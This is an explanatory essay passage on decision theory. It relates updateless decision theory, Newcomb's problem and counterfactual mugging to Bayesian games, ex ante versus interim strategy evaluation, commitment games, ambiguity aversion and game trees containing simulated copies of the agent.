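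**Being predicted or copied.** In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since its choice cannot change what is in the closed one. An updateless agent takes only the closed box. Rating strategies by the prior is not enough to produce this choice, because a CDT agent that made its plan after the prediction but before seeing the boxes would still plan to take both. An EDT agent takes only the closed box because it treats the prediction as depending on its choice. But it does not rate strategies by the prior. It updates on what it observes, and so refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger.

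The same issue arises without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein have two identical programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the other program cooperates with probability *p*, a CDT agent calculates that cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that recognises that the two outputs must match will cooperate and get 2.

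To apply this claim in general, an agent needs an account of what would follow if its program gave another output. Soares and Fallenstein explain why this is difficult. A deterministic program returns exactly one output in a given situation, so a complete description of the world gives every other output a probability of zero. EDT cannot evaluate those other outputs, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty does not solve the problem. If an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt its circuits, then when it considers taking that action, it should conclude that it has been damaged, and so the action may look bad. CDT avoids this by treating the action as independent of its causes, but that also removes the link between the agent and its copy.

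In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a similar concern about a later theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which also has the agent consider different outputs of its own decision procedure. He objects that a fixed procedure can't return a different output, so the agent has to suppose something impossible.

The agent must also decide which correlations to count. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. AlephNeil argues that an updateless agent should smoke, because the lesion could affect the choice only by fixing part of the agent's program in advance, and the theory is about what the whole program should be. One commenter who otherwise approved of AlephNeil's summary thought this reframing seemed like cheating.

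These difficulties do not arise in counterfactual mugging as Nesov poses it, because he stipulates how the prediction varies with the agent's choice. An agent that had to discover such connections for itself would need the general account, for which Dai's mathematical intuition is a placeholder.

**Uncertainty about mathematics.** Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid on odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $450. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should still pay after calculating that the digit is odd.

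This case is harder for the theory than a coin toss because the digit, unlike the coin, could not have come out differently. The agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements, including some that are false, and a way to determine what its program would do and receive if one of those false statements were true. It also needs a reason to start from one state of ignorance instead of another, because a perfect reasoner would have known the digit from the beginning. An agent that starts out knowing less can benefit from more bets of this kind, but it has less mathematics with which to work out the best strategy.

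## Choosing a strategy before learning one's type in a Bayesian game

A UDT1.1 agent chooses a map from every possible input to an output before it looks at its own input. Game theorists have described strategies in much the same way since the 1960s, in games where players have private information, and they often rate these strategies by expected payoff before the information arrives. In the standard model, however, a player who waits for the information and updates on it will choose the same acts.

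### Types and the lottery that assigns them

The economist John Harsanyi developed the Bayesian game to model situations in which players do not know one another's payoffs. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

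Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this regress with a lottery. Chance draws a type for each player, which represents all of that player's private information. A firm's type covers its costs, its finances and what it knows about its rival. All players know the lottery's probabilities, which are their common prior. Each player sees only its own type and updates the prior on it to get probabilities for the other players' types. Game theorists call the result a Bayesian game.

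A strategy in a Bayesian game gives an act, or probabilities over acts, for each type the player might have. A player with two possible types and two acts has four pure strategies. An updateless agent's map has the same form but uses inputs instead of types.

A player can rate a strategy at two stages. At the ex ante stage, it does not know its own type and averages over all players' types using the prior. At the interim stage, it knows its own type and averages only over the other players' types, using updated probabilities. An updateless agent keeps using the ex ante rating even after it learns its type.

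Game theorists often treat the ex ante stage as a convenient fiction. Harsanyi thought it unrealistic to suppose that a player exists for a time without knowing its own type. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the stage a metaphor that spares theorists from working directly with beliefs about beliefs. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, notes that the situations researchers want to model often have no such stage. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* goes further and argues that the stage is meaningless if the model only represents what players believe about one another's beliefs.

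Harsanyi also describes a version of the model that he credits to the economist Reinhard Selten, in which nobody has to choose without knowing their type. Each type is a separate player with its own payoff, and a lottery determines which types take part. Harsanyi considers the two versions essentially equivalent.

### Why both stages usually recommend the same acts

Suppose that the other players' strategies are fixed. Let P(*t*) be the prior probability that a player has type *t*, and let V(*a*, *t*) be the expected payoff of act *a* once the player knows it is type *t*. A strategy *s* that assigns the act *s*(*t*) to each type has the ex ante payoff

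U(*s*) = Σ P(*t*) × V(*s*(*t*), *t*)

where the sum covers all of the player's types. The proof that the two stages agree takes two lines:

1. Changing the act for one type changes only that type's term in the sum.
2. If every P(*t*) is above zero, the sum is therefore as large as possible if and only if each type's act maximises its own V.

Endriss (2024), in lecture notes also titled *Bayesian Games*, describes this as solving an independent problem for each type. Learning the type removes the other terms and divides the remaining one by P(*t*), and neither changes which act is best. For the same reason, the updateless agent in Dai's urn example gave the same answers as a Bayesian.

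In one of Endriss's examples, two people each decide whether to fight. The second person is either weak or strong, and only that person knows which. If the first person fights, the second earns −1 by holding back. Fighting back earns the second person −2 if weak and 1 if strong. The table shows the ex ante payoffs of the second person's four strategies for two priors.

| Second person's strategy | Weak with probability 1/2 | Weak with probability 9/10 |
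|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Fight only if strong | 0 | −0.8 |
| Fight only if weak | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Never fight | −1 | −1 |

"Fight only if strong" is best in both columns. Each type would also choose the action it prescribes, since the weak type prefers −1 to −2 and the strong type prefers 1 to −1. The prior changes how much the strategy is worth to the second person, but not which strategy is best. The first person doesn't know the other's type, so the prior does affect their choice. Against this strategy, fighting is better for them only if the probability that the second person is weak is above 1/3.

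Harsanyi noted an exception for types with prior probability zero. Their terms in the sum are zero whatever they do, so a strategy can be optimal ex ante and still assign such a type a bad act. This matters when types vary continuously. If a firm's costs could be any amount between $10 and $20, each exact amount may have probability zero. Manea prefers to define equilibrium at the interim stage for this reason.

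The proof also requires every type of a player to expect the same behaviour from the others. Manea gives an example in which dropping this assumption matters. Player 1 learns whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely, and then bets or passes. Passing earns 0. In state A, a bet wins 1 if player 2 chooses left and loses 2 if player 2 chooses right. In state B, these two payoffs are swapped. Player 2, who does not know the state, earns a tiny amount by choosing left if player 1 bets, and earns 1 by choosing right if player 1 passes.

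At the interim stage, player 1 might bet in state A because it expects left, or bet in state B because it expects right. Each bet is reasonable given its own expectation, so player 2 cannot rule out that player 1 would bet in both states, and might choose left. Ex ante, however, player 1 has only one expectation about player 2. Betting in both states loses 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does, so player 1 rejects that strategy. Player 2 can then infer that player 1 will pass in at least one state, and chooses right. Player 1's best strategy is to pass in A and bet in B.

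Ex ante reasoning therefore leaves only one possible outcome, while interim reasoning rules out none. Manea considers ex ante reasoning appropriate if there really is an ex ante stage. The difference disappears in equilibrium, because every type then correctly anticipates what the other players will do.

### When one type's payoff depends on another type's act

The two-line proof requires separability, meaning that a type's payoff depends on the player's strategy only through the act the strategy assigns to that type. The theorem that a perfect-recall agent's best plan is time consistent relies on a similar separation between sequences of events.

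Counterfactual mugging violates the condition. The agent's "types" are heads and tails. If it pays with probability *x* after heads, its ex ante payoff is

½ × (−100*x*) + ½ × (1,000*x*) = 450*x*

The second term is the payoff on tails, but it depends on *x*, the agent's choice on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updates on it keeps only the first term, which is highest when *x* = 0, whereas the full sum is highest when *x* = 1.

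The best strategy now depends on the prior. If the coin lands heads with probability *h*, paying is better only if 1,000(1 − *h*) is more than 100*h*, which means *h* must be below 10/11. In the fighting example, the second person could choose correctly with any prior that gave both types some probability.

An ordinary Bayesian game cannot represent the payoff on tails, because its payoffs depend on the players' actual types and actions, while the agent's payoff on tails depends on what it would have done on heads. To represent this, the game needs someone who responds to the agent's whole strategy. Economists have long studied such situations, although they usually explain how the others learn the strategy or how an agreement binds the agent to it.

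### Strategies that others observe

In a leadership game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and another observes it before choosing their own. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) traces the idea to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm benefits if it can commit to a production quantity before its competitor chooses.

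*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the advantage with a small game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top earns the leader 1 more than bottom, whatever the follower does. So if both choose at the same time, the leader chooses top, the follower's best response is left, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower chooses right, and the leader gets 3.

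The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If the leader chooses bottom with probability *b*, the follower expects 1 − *b* from left and 2*b* from right, so the follower chooses right when *b* is above 1/3, which gives the leader an expected payoff of 4 − *b*. The leader earns 3.5 by mixing evenly and almost 3.67 by setting *b* just above 1/3.

The even mixture has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Suppose the leader privately tosses a coin and plays top on heads and bottom on tails. The follower knows this strategy but not how the coin landed, and chooses right. The leader gets 4 on heads and 3 on tails. When the coin lands tails, the leader would like to switch to top and get 4, since the follower's choice no longer depends on what the leader does. But the leader gets 4 on heads only because the follower expects bottom on tails. If the leader's strategy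 were to play top on both, the follower would choose left and the leader would get 2 either way.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analyse such commitments for all finite two-player games. They show that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the payoffs the same player gets in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game.

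Security planners have used the model. Guards cannot be everywhere, so they patrol at random, and a robber can watch the pattern over time but doesn't know today's route. In 2008, Los Angeles International Airport was testing ARMOR, a scheduling system that chooses the probabilities with an algorithm by Paruchuri and colleagues. A guard has an ordinary reason to follow the random draw, because ignoring it whenever another route looked better would eventually change the pattern that robbers see. The agent in counterfactual mugging lacks this reason because it plays only once.

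The algorithm also shows that separability can hold for one player in a game and fail for another. The guard does not know which of several types of robber is watching. Harsanyi's method would treat the robber as one player whose strategy gives an act for every type. With ten types and five possible targets, that player would have 5¹⁰ strategies, or nearly 10 million. Paruchuri and colleagues avoid this by working out each type's best response separately. This works because the guard has already committed, so one type's choice does not affect another's payoff. But the guard has to choose one strategy against all the types, and finding the best one is still NP-hard.

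### Agreements made before anyone knows their type

Insurance also makes one type's payoff depend on what another type would do. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy exactly one of their harvests, and that each harvest is equally likely to be destroyed. The surviving harvest is 100 sacks of grain. Each farmer gets a payoff of 10 from 100 sacks, 7 from 50 sacks, and 0 from none. Without an agreement, each farmer's expected payoff is 5. If they agree to split the surviving harvest evenly, each is certain to get 7.

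After the flood, the farmer whose land stayed dry would rather keep all 10 than share and be left with 7. The agreement can help a farmer who loses a harvest only if both are bound to share when their own harvest survives. If they wait until after the flood to negotiate, the farmer with the dry land has no reason to sign.

Economists define efficiency separately for the two stages. An arrangement is ex ante efficient if no feasible alternative raises one person's expected payoff, calculated before anyone knows their type, without lowering someone else's. It is interim efficient if no feasible alternative benefits one type of one person without harming another type or another person. The interim standard treats the lucky and unlucky versions of a farmer as different people. Letting each farmer keep their own harvest is therefore interim efficient, because any sharing harms the lucky type,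 but it is not ex ante efficient. Splitting the harvest is efficient by both standards.

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six versions of efficiency, which differ in when people judge their welfare and in whether a rule must give them a reason to be honest about their private information. A farmer who can hide a good harvest, for example, may claim to have lost it. They also give an example in which everyone votes to abandon a rule that is efficient among those that give people a reason to be honest. This can happen because efficiency considers every possible type, but only the actual types vote. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can survive such a vote, and prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

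In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi considers a game in which two players can cooperate, and argues that a table of ex ante payoffs can misrepresent it. Such a table assumes "immediate commitment", as if the players could bind themselves before learning their types, but real players make "delayed" commitments because they already know their types when they negotiate. He recommends keeping strategies as maps from types to acts but rating them by each type's own expected payoff. Dai proposes nearly the opposite, that an agent should act as if it had committed immediately even though it had no chance to do so.

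Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, describe a club whose members write a constitution, typically a voting procedure, before they know what they will want when they use it. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how private information limits what people can achieve by contract, and how that limit depends on when they commit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, find cases where players can cooperate fully if each can commit to revealing private information on certain conditions, but not if they can only reveal it unconditionally.

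In all of these cases, the parties accept the rules before they know how the rules will affect them, and a court or something similar holds them to the agreement. Nesov rules out any prior agreement by having the agent hear about the game only after the toss. Economics offers many examples in which following the ex ante best strategy means accepting a loss, but these examples do not show that a player who never made an agreement should accept a loss.

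### Ambiguity without prediction or contracts

Ex ante and interim choices can also differ because of how an agent weighs uncertainty, even if nobody predicts its behaviour or makes a contract with it. Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, discusses a version of Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem. An urn contains ten balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. The agent can either bet on a colour, winning 1 if it is right, or take a lottery that pays slightly less than 1, say 0.9, with probability 1/2.

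Many people prefer the lottery because they know its odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In one common model, the agent rates each option by its expected payoff in the worst case. A bet on either black or red is rated 0, since there may be no balls of that color, and the lottery is rated 0.45.

The economist Howard Raiffa suggested a better plan, which is to toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and red if it lands tails. If the urn contains *k* black balls, the expected payoff is

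½ × *k*/10 + ½ × (10 − *k*)/10 = ½

for every value of *k*. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 even in the worst case. But suppose the coin lands heads. The plan now requires a bet on black, which is worth 0 in the worst case, while the lottery is still worth 0.45. The agent wants to abandon its plan, although the coin has told it nothing about the urn.

The bet on red protects the agent against an urn with few black balls, but only while it is still possible that the coin will land tails. The agent's payoff on heads does not depend on what it would have done on tails, so the separability condition holds for payoffs. It fails for the agent's valuation of the plan, because the worst case for the whole plan is 0.5, while the average of the worst cases after heads and tails is 0. A Bayesian agent has a single prior over the contents of the urn and takes a weighted average, so it has no such conflict.

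Bade describes two principles that an ambiguity-averse agent cannot both satisfy in this case. One is to follow any plan that was best ex ante, which would require the agent to start preferring a bet on black to the lottery once the coin lands heads. The other is to keep the same preferences after learning something irrelevant, which would require it to take the lottery. Bade proposes a compromise called semi-consistency, under which an agent follows the best plan that does not involve randomising, but keeps the same preferences when a coin lands. Such an agent foresees that it would abandon Raiffa's plan, so it takes the lottery from the start.

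An agent that does follow every ex ante best plan would carry out Raiffa's plan. Bade shows that such agents behave indistinguishably from Bayesians. In the urn problem, an observer would see the agent turn down the lottery and bet on a colour, just like a Bayesian who thought half the balls were black.

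## Writing prediction problems as games with imperfect recall

An ordinary decision tree, like an ordinary Bayesian game, cannot represent a predictor that responds to what the agent would have done. A modeller can include such a predictor by assuming that it runs a copy of the agent to forecast the agent's choice. The copy's choice then becomes a decision point in the tree. It belongs in the same information set as the real choice because an agent facing the decision cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original.

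### Two problems as trees

In Newcomb's problem, the copy chooses first. If it takes only the closed box, the predictor puts $1 million in that box. Otherwise, the predictor leaves the box empty. The real agent then makes the same choice.

| | Real agent takes one box | Real agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Copy takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Copy takes both | $0 | $1,000 |

Every run of events passes through the information set twice, so the agent is absentminded, like the driver, and needs one instruction for both choices. If it takes one box with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

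1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000 + 999,000*p*

which is highest at *p* = 1. Planning in the ordinary way therefore leads the agent to take one box.

In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss comes first. After heads, the predictor asks the real agent for $100. After tails, it runs a copy, shows the copy a coin that seems to have landed heads, and asks the copy for $100. If the copy agrees, the predictor gives the real agent $1,000. The expected payoff of paying with probability *x* is again 450*x*, so the best plan is to pay.

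This tree has perfect recall, despite the copy, because each run passes through the information set only once and the agent has no earlier choices to forget. The agent is like the poker player who holds a Queen and doesn't know the opponent's card. The theorem that a best plan stays best under perfect recall therefore applies, and even an agent that updates by Bayes' rule will pay. When the predictor asks for money, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original, which would lose $100, or the copy, whose consent earns $1,000.

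The agent in Nesov's version knows that the coin landed heads, but in the tree it knows only that it has seen heads, which it would also have seen as a copy after tails. It has therefore learned nothing about the coin, so updating no longer leads it to refuse. Someone who is sure of not being a simulation faces a different problem, and this tree can't be used to work out what they should do.

### One player in place of several

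*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2014) proposed trees of this kind as a simplified model of updateless decision theory. The agent chooses the behavioural strategy with the highest expected payoff from the root. This solves the absentminded driver's problem immediately, and it solves counterfactual mugging once the tree includes the predictor's simulation.

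The model also covers several people who share a goal, if their decisions are put in sequence and they are treated as one forgetful player, like the partners in bridge. One of cousin_it's examples is a problem named after another forum user, Psy-Kosh. In its usual form, a fair coin determines how many of ten people become "deciders", one after heads and nine after tails. The deciders cannot communicate, and each answers yes or no. If they all say yes, a charity receives $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If they all say no, it receives $700 either way. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

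Before the toss, a plan for everyone to say yes is worth $550, and one for everyone to say no is worth $700. But someone who becomes a decider should now think that tails has probability 9/10. If they expect the other deciders to answer as they do, yes seems to be worth $910. This reasoning gives too much weight to tails, because nine people make the calculation after tails and only one does after heads, although there is only one donation either way.

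When the ten people are modelled as one player, answering "no" gives the higher expected donation at the root. The calculation never uses the probability of being at a particular point in an information set, which cousin_it considers an advantage. The ten people also don't need to worry about whether the others are updateless, because when everyone wants the same thing, no one can gain by departing alone from the best joint plan.

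A decider who considers only their own answer might not find that plan. If everyone else is going to say yes, switching to no would lower the expected donation from $910 to $70, so "everyone says yes" passes the action-stage test. The model compares whole strategies, as UDT1.1 does, so it avoids this mistake and also solves Dai's problem of the two copies in numbered rooms.

### A causal reasoner who may be the simulation

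A CDT agent normally takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate whether changing such an agent's beliefs about its own position could lead it to the best plan.

Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the closed box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is

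½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reaches the same figure, on the condition that the simulation cares about what the real person receives. The simulation will probably stop running soon after it chooses, so it will never spend the money. If it cared only about itself, its choice would matter to it only if it were the real person, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that thinks almost exactly as the real person does and can never be sure it isn't that person. The game tree avoids this question by assigning one payoff to each ending, which both the simulation and the real person want to maximise.

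The predictor can be imperfect. Suppose it is right 75% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Judged in advance, taking one box has an expected value of $750,000, and taking both has an expected value of $251,000. Cooper and colleagues represent this predictor with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the closed box. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box.

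The agent now makes one choice after heads and two after tails, so the problem has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. A CDT agent takes one box in either case, because it expects to gain about $332,667 by doing so as a thirder and $249,250 as a halfer. But only thirding guarantees that a CDT agent will endorse the best plan in every problem with exact copies.

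### When simulations can stand in for a predictor

Cooper and colleagues then describe other kinds of predictors, each with a dependence function that gives the probabilities of the predictor's actions for every strategy the agent might have. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, a predictor that runs one copy fills the closed box with probability *p*. The 75% predictor fills it with probability 1/4 + *p*/2.

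A modeller can exactly replace a predictor with simulations if some fixed number of them, plus a rule for acting on the results, would produce the same function. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the function is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions that can be written without negative coefficients. Each term then corresponds to one pattern of results. For example, if the agent takes one box with probability *p*, a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority fills the box with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The first term covers the case where all three simulations take one box, and the second covers the case where exactly two do.

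Neal calculates that the best strategy against this majority predictor is to take one box with probability of about 0.99983, which earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. An agent using this strategy occasionally collects the extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, and the predictor still predicts one box if only one of its three simulations takes both.

Neal's formula for the gain from a single choice implies that "always take both boxes" also passes the CDT test. If every other simulation takes both boxes, a simulation that takes only one does not change the majority, so the agent sees no benefit in switching. It keeps taking both boxes and earns $1,000. A causal reasoner may therefore fail to find the best plan even if it believes that it may be a simulation.

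Some predictors cannot be replaced exactly by simulations of the agent. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), so that the box is certainly full when *p* = 1/2 and certainly empty when *p* = 0. However many times the predictor simulates an agent with *p* = 1/2, every simulation might take both boxes. Simulations of an agent with *p* = 0 always take both boxes, so no rule based on the simulated choices can guarantee a full box for the first agent and an empty one for the second.

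An approximation is still possible whenever the function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in strategy changes the prediction only slightly. The predictor runs many simulations and uses the fraction that take one box as *p*. Cooper and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the best strategies in the approximate problems approach those in the original. If the function has a slope everywhere, they also give a method that needs no simulations. The agent weights each part of the world that depends on it by how strongly that part responds to small changes in the agent's strategy, and treats the weights like numbers of copies. With these beliefs, the best plan always passes the CDT test.

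No version of the method works when the prediction depends discontinuously on the agent's probability of acting. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, someone offers the agent a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance, however small, that the agent would drink. The agent gets 1 from drinking safe wine, 0 from not drinking and −100 from drinking poison. Any finite number of simulations could miss a one-in-a-million chance of drinking, but this predictor never does.

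The best plan is never to drink. But an agent that follows this plan knows the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is part of the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink anyway. A CDT agent therefore wants to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that this holds for any reasonable beliefs about its position that give some probability to being the real agent and none to situations that its plan rules out. An agent that chose the best strategy in advance and followed it would not drink.

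### Predictors that do not run a copy

A predictor can be accurate without simulating anyone. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet, and perhaps also in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor might forecast people's choices with 80% accuracy by consulting church membership lists or restaurant orders. That is enough for the two theories to conflict, since EDT recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

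Neal argues that people in this town should take both boxes. Residents have only a vague idea of how upbringing, books or ancestry connect their choice to the forecast. Neal thinks that if they knew the exact connections, taking both boxes would clearly be right whatever those connections were, so it is also right when they don't know them. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who replies to a similar argument that learning the common cause changes the problem, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the agent learns the cause.

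The natural tree for the town has no copy in it. Chance determines each resident's background, the predictor fills the box accordingly, and the resident chooses without knowing the result. If the box is full with probability *f* whatever the resident's strategy, the expected payoff is

1,000,000*f* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

which is highest at *p* = 0. Choosing the best strategy in advance now means taking both boxes.

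*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) likewise traces the two answers to two ways of setting up the problem. In one, the agent chooses a probability for each act, and the forecast depends on the act. The agent should then take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. In the other, agent and predictor set their probabilities independently, and the agent should take both boxes. Neal objects that treating choice and prediction as independent removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. The objection also applies to the tree for the town, which does not show that residents who take one box are more likely to find it full.

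Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason to include a copy of the agent even when the predictor does not run one. Whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the agent believes the prediction will match its own act exactly, it should perhaps treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself.

This reply is strongest when the predictor works through the agent's reasoning by some other means, such as analysing its program. It is much weaker in Neal's town, where a restaurant order correlates with a resident's choice but would have been the same if the resident had thought harder and chosen differently. The smoking lesion raises the same difficulty, because the lesion correlates with the decision to smoke, yet few people would conclude that a smoker might *be* the lesion.

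Neal doubts that anything short of simulation could predict people almost perfectly, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists of certain processes, whatever carries them out. On this view, a detailed enough simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. If simulations were not conscious, people would know they were not simulations, and Neal would treat the predictor like the one in the town. Neal therefore thinks CDT gives the right answer throughout, recommending taking both boxes when the prediction is statistical and one box when it comes from a single accurate simulation.

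### What the modeller decides before drawing the tree

Deciding whether to give the predictor its own decision point is much harder than doing the arithmetic once the tree exists, and it largely determines the answer. Cooper and colleagues build this decision into the dependence function, which describes how the agent expects the rest of the world to vary with its strategy. They define the best plan as an EDT agent would, by the payoff to expect given each strategy. They acknowledge that if the predictor had relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent planning at any later time would still plan to take both boxes.

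Drawing the tree already requires a view about which correlations count, so the tree cannot be used to settle the dispute between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's problem. A commenter on cousin_it's post accepted that anyone can find the best strategy for a given diagram, but said there must also be a theory for why the diagram "should be drawn THIS way and not THAT way".

The modeller also has to decide what the copy can observe. If it knew it was a copy, its choice would belong to a separate information set. The best plan would then be to take one box in the simulation and both in reality, which would earn $1,001,000. Tewolde and colleagues give a real example of a test that failed in this way. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected when they were undergoing emissions tests, a scandal that emerged in 2015.

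Requiring identical observations can also be too strict. Cooper and colleagues describe twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. If each twin is certain which twin they are, a CDT agent will defect because it ignores the link between their choices. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give some probability to being in a position where its observations would have been different. This goes beyond the usual meaning of an information set.

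The modeller also has to choose whether copies of an agent can randomise independently. Suppose two identical copies in identical rooms win only if they choose differently. With behavioural strategies, they can toss separate coins and win half the time. If each runs the same deterministic program on the same input, they always lose. The researcher Scott Garrabrant raised this case in a comment on cousin_it's post and argued that which model fits is an empirical question. cousin_it replied that letting the absentminded driver toss a coin at each intersection seems reasonable, but agreed that modellers could remove randomisation where it does not apply. Cooper and colleagues' results rely on independent randomisation, and their paper shows that this assumption cannot simply be dropped.

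The predictor may have aims of its own, although the trees above treat it as a mechanism with a fixed rule. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* points out that if the predictor is a player, the problem is no longer a decision for one agent, and the predictor may also be able to choose its accuracy.

### Payoffs that depend directly on the strategy

A modeller can avoid the question of who is a copy by letting payoffs depend on the agent's strategy as well as on its acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) introduced Newcomblike decision processes for this purpose. These extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent's current state and act determine the probabilities of the next state. In the Newcomblike version, those probabilities and the rewards can also depend on the probabilities with which the agent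 chooses its acts.

One example is a self-driving car. Other drivers may learn that a certain model never takes risks and start to cut in front of it. An experiment that picked a careful or aggressive driving style at random each day would miss this effect, because the other drivers would not know which style the car was using that day.

Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. An agent that takes one box with probability *p* finds 10 in the closed box with probability *p*, and taking both boxes adds 5. Its average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so the best strategy is to take one box every time. But if the strategy that determines the chance of finding 10 is held fixed, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

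This matters for agents that learn by estimating the value of each act from experience. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a strategy, that strategy must be "ratifiable", meaning that it uses only acts that are best given that strategy. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes and earning 5 instead of 10. In other problems, the agent may never settle on a strategy.

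The tree and the decision process have the same best strategy but differ in what a single act can affect. In the tree, an agent considering one act may be the copy, so its act may fill the box. In the decision process, the prediction depends on the strategy, and a single departure from the strategy doesn't change the prediction. The best strategy therefore passes the action-stage test in the tree but fails it in the decision process. Adding a copy makes the best strategy look reasonable to an agent considering a single act, but an agent that chooses whole strategies doesn't need the copy.

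Bell and colleagues' model is also more flexible than a leadership game, in which the other players always respond in their own best interest. In a Newcomblike decision process, people can respond to the agent's strategy irrationally, or based on a crude idea of it, but the modeller still has to specify how they respond.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a learning agent that chooses the best strategy in a version of Newcomb's problem. The visible box contains $1, and taking one box is best if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent consistently took one box above that level and both boxes below it. It had full information about the payoffs, so it did not have to learn that they depended on its strategy.

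### Coins whose result the agent can compute

A commenter on cousin_it's post proposed using the same tree as in the original counterfactual mugging for the version with a digit of pi, giving odd and even probability 1/2 each. The best strategy in this tree is to pay, even if the agent has calculated the digit.

cousin_it agreed that the diagram gives the right answer but objected that it does not explain what these probabilities mean. If the digit is odd, the branch where it is even describes a world that contradicts itself. It is unclear why calculating the digit by another method in that world should also give an even number, instead of making the calculator break down.

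The commenter then suggested that the agent could exploit this by looking for contradictions that follow from the digit's supposed value and paying only if it found one. It would then pay only when the predictor was imagining a false value, and so collect the prize without ever losing $100. Whether this is possible depends on what the predictor does when it imagines a different digit, which the tree leaves out. The tree also assumes that the agent cannot tell the real and imagined cases apart, because it puts them in one information set.

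A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Using one to supply the missing probabilities raises a problem that *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists as one of its two obstacles, the lack of updatelessness about computations. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, and an agent that avoids this by fixing its strategy early has to rely on probabilities that may be very poor.

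### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Including a copy of the agent in the game tree assumes that the predictor is powerful enough to run the agent. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent is more powerful than the predictor. The predictor reasons about the agent's program in some simpler way, perhaps by searching for a short proof that the agent will take one box. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor will conclude before choosing.

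An agent that has worked out the forecast may treat the contents of the closed box as settled and take both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that could not work out the forecast, and reliably took only the closed box, would have received $1 million.

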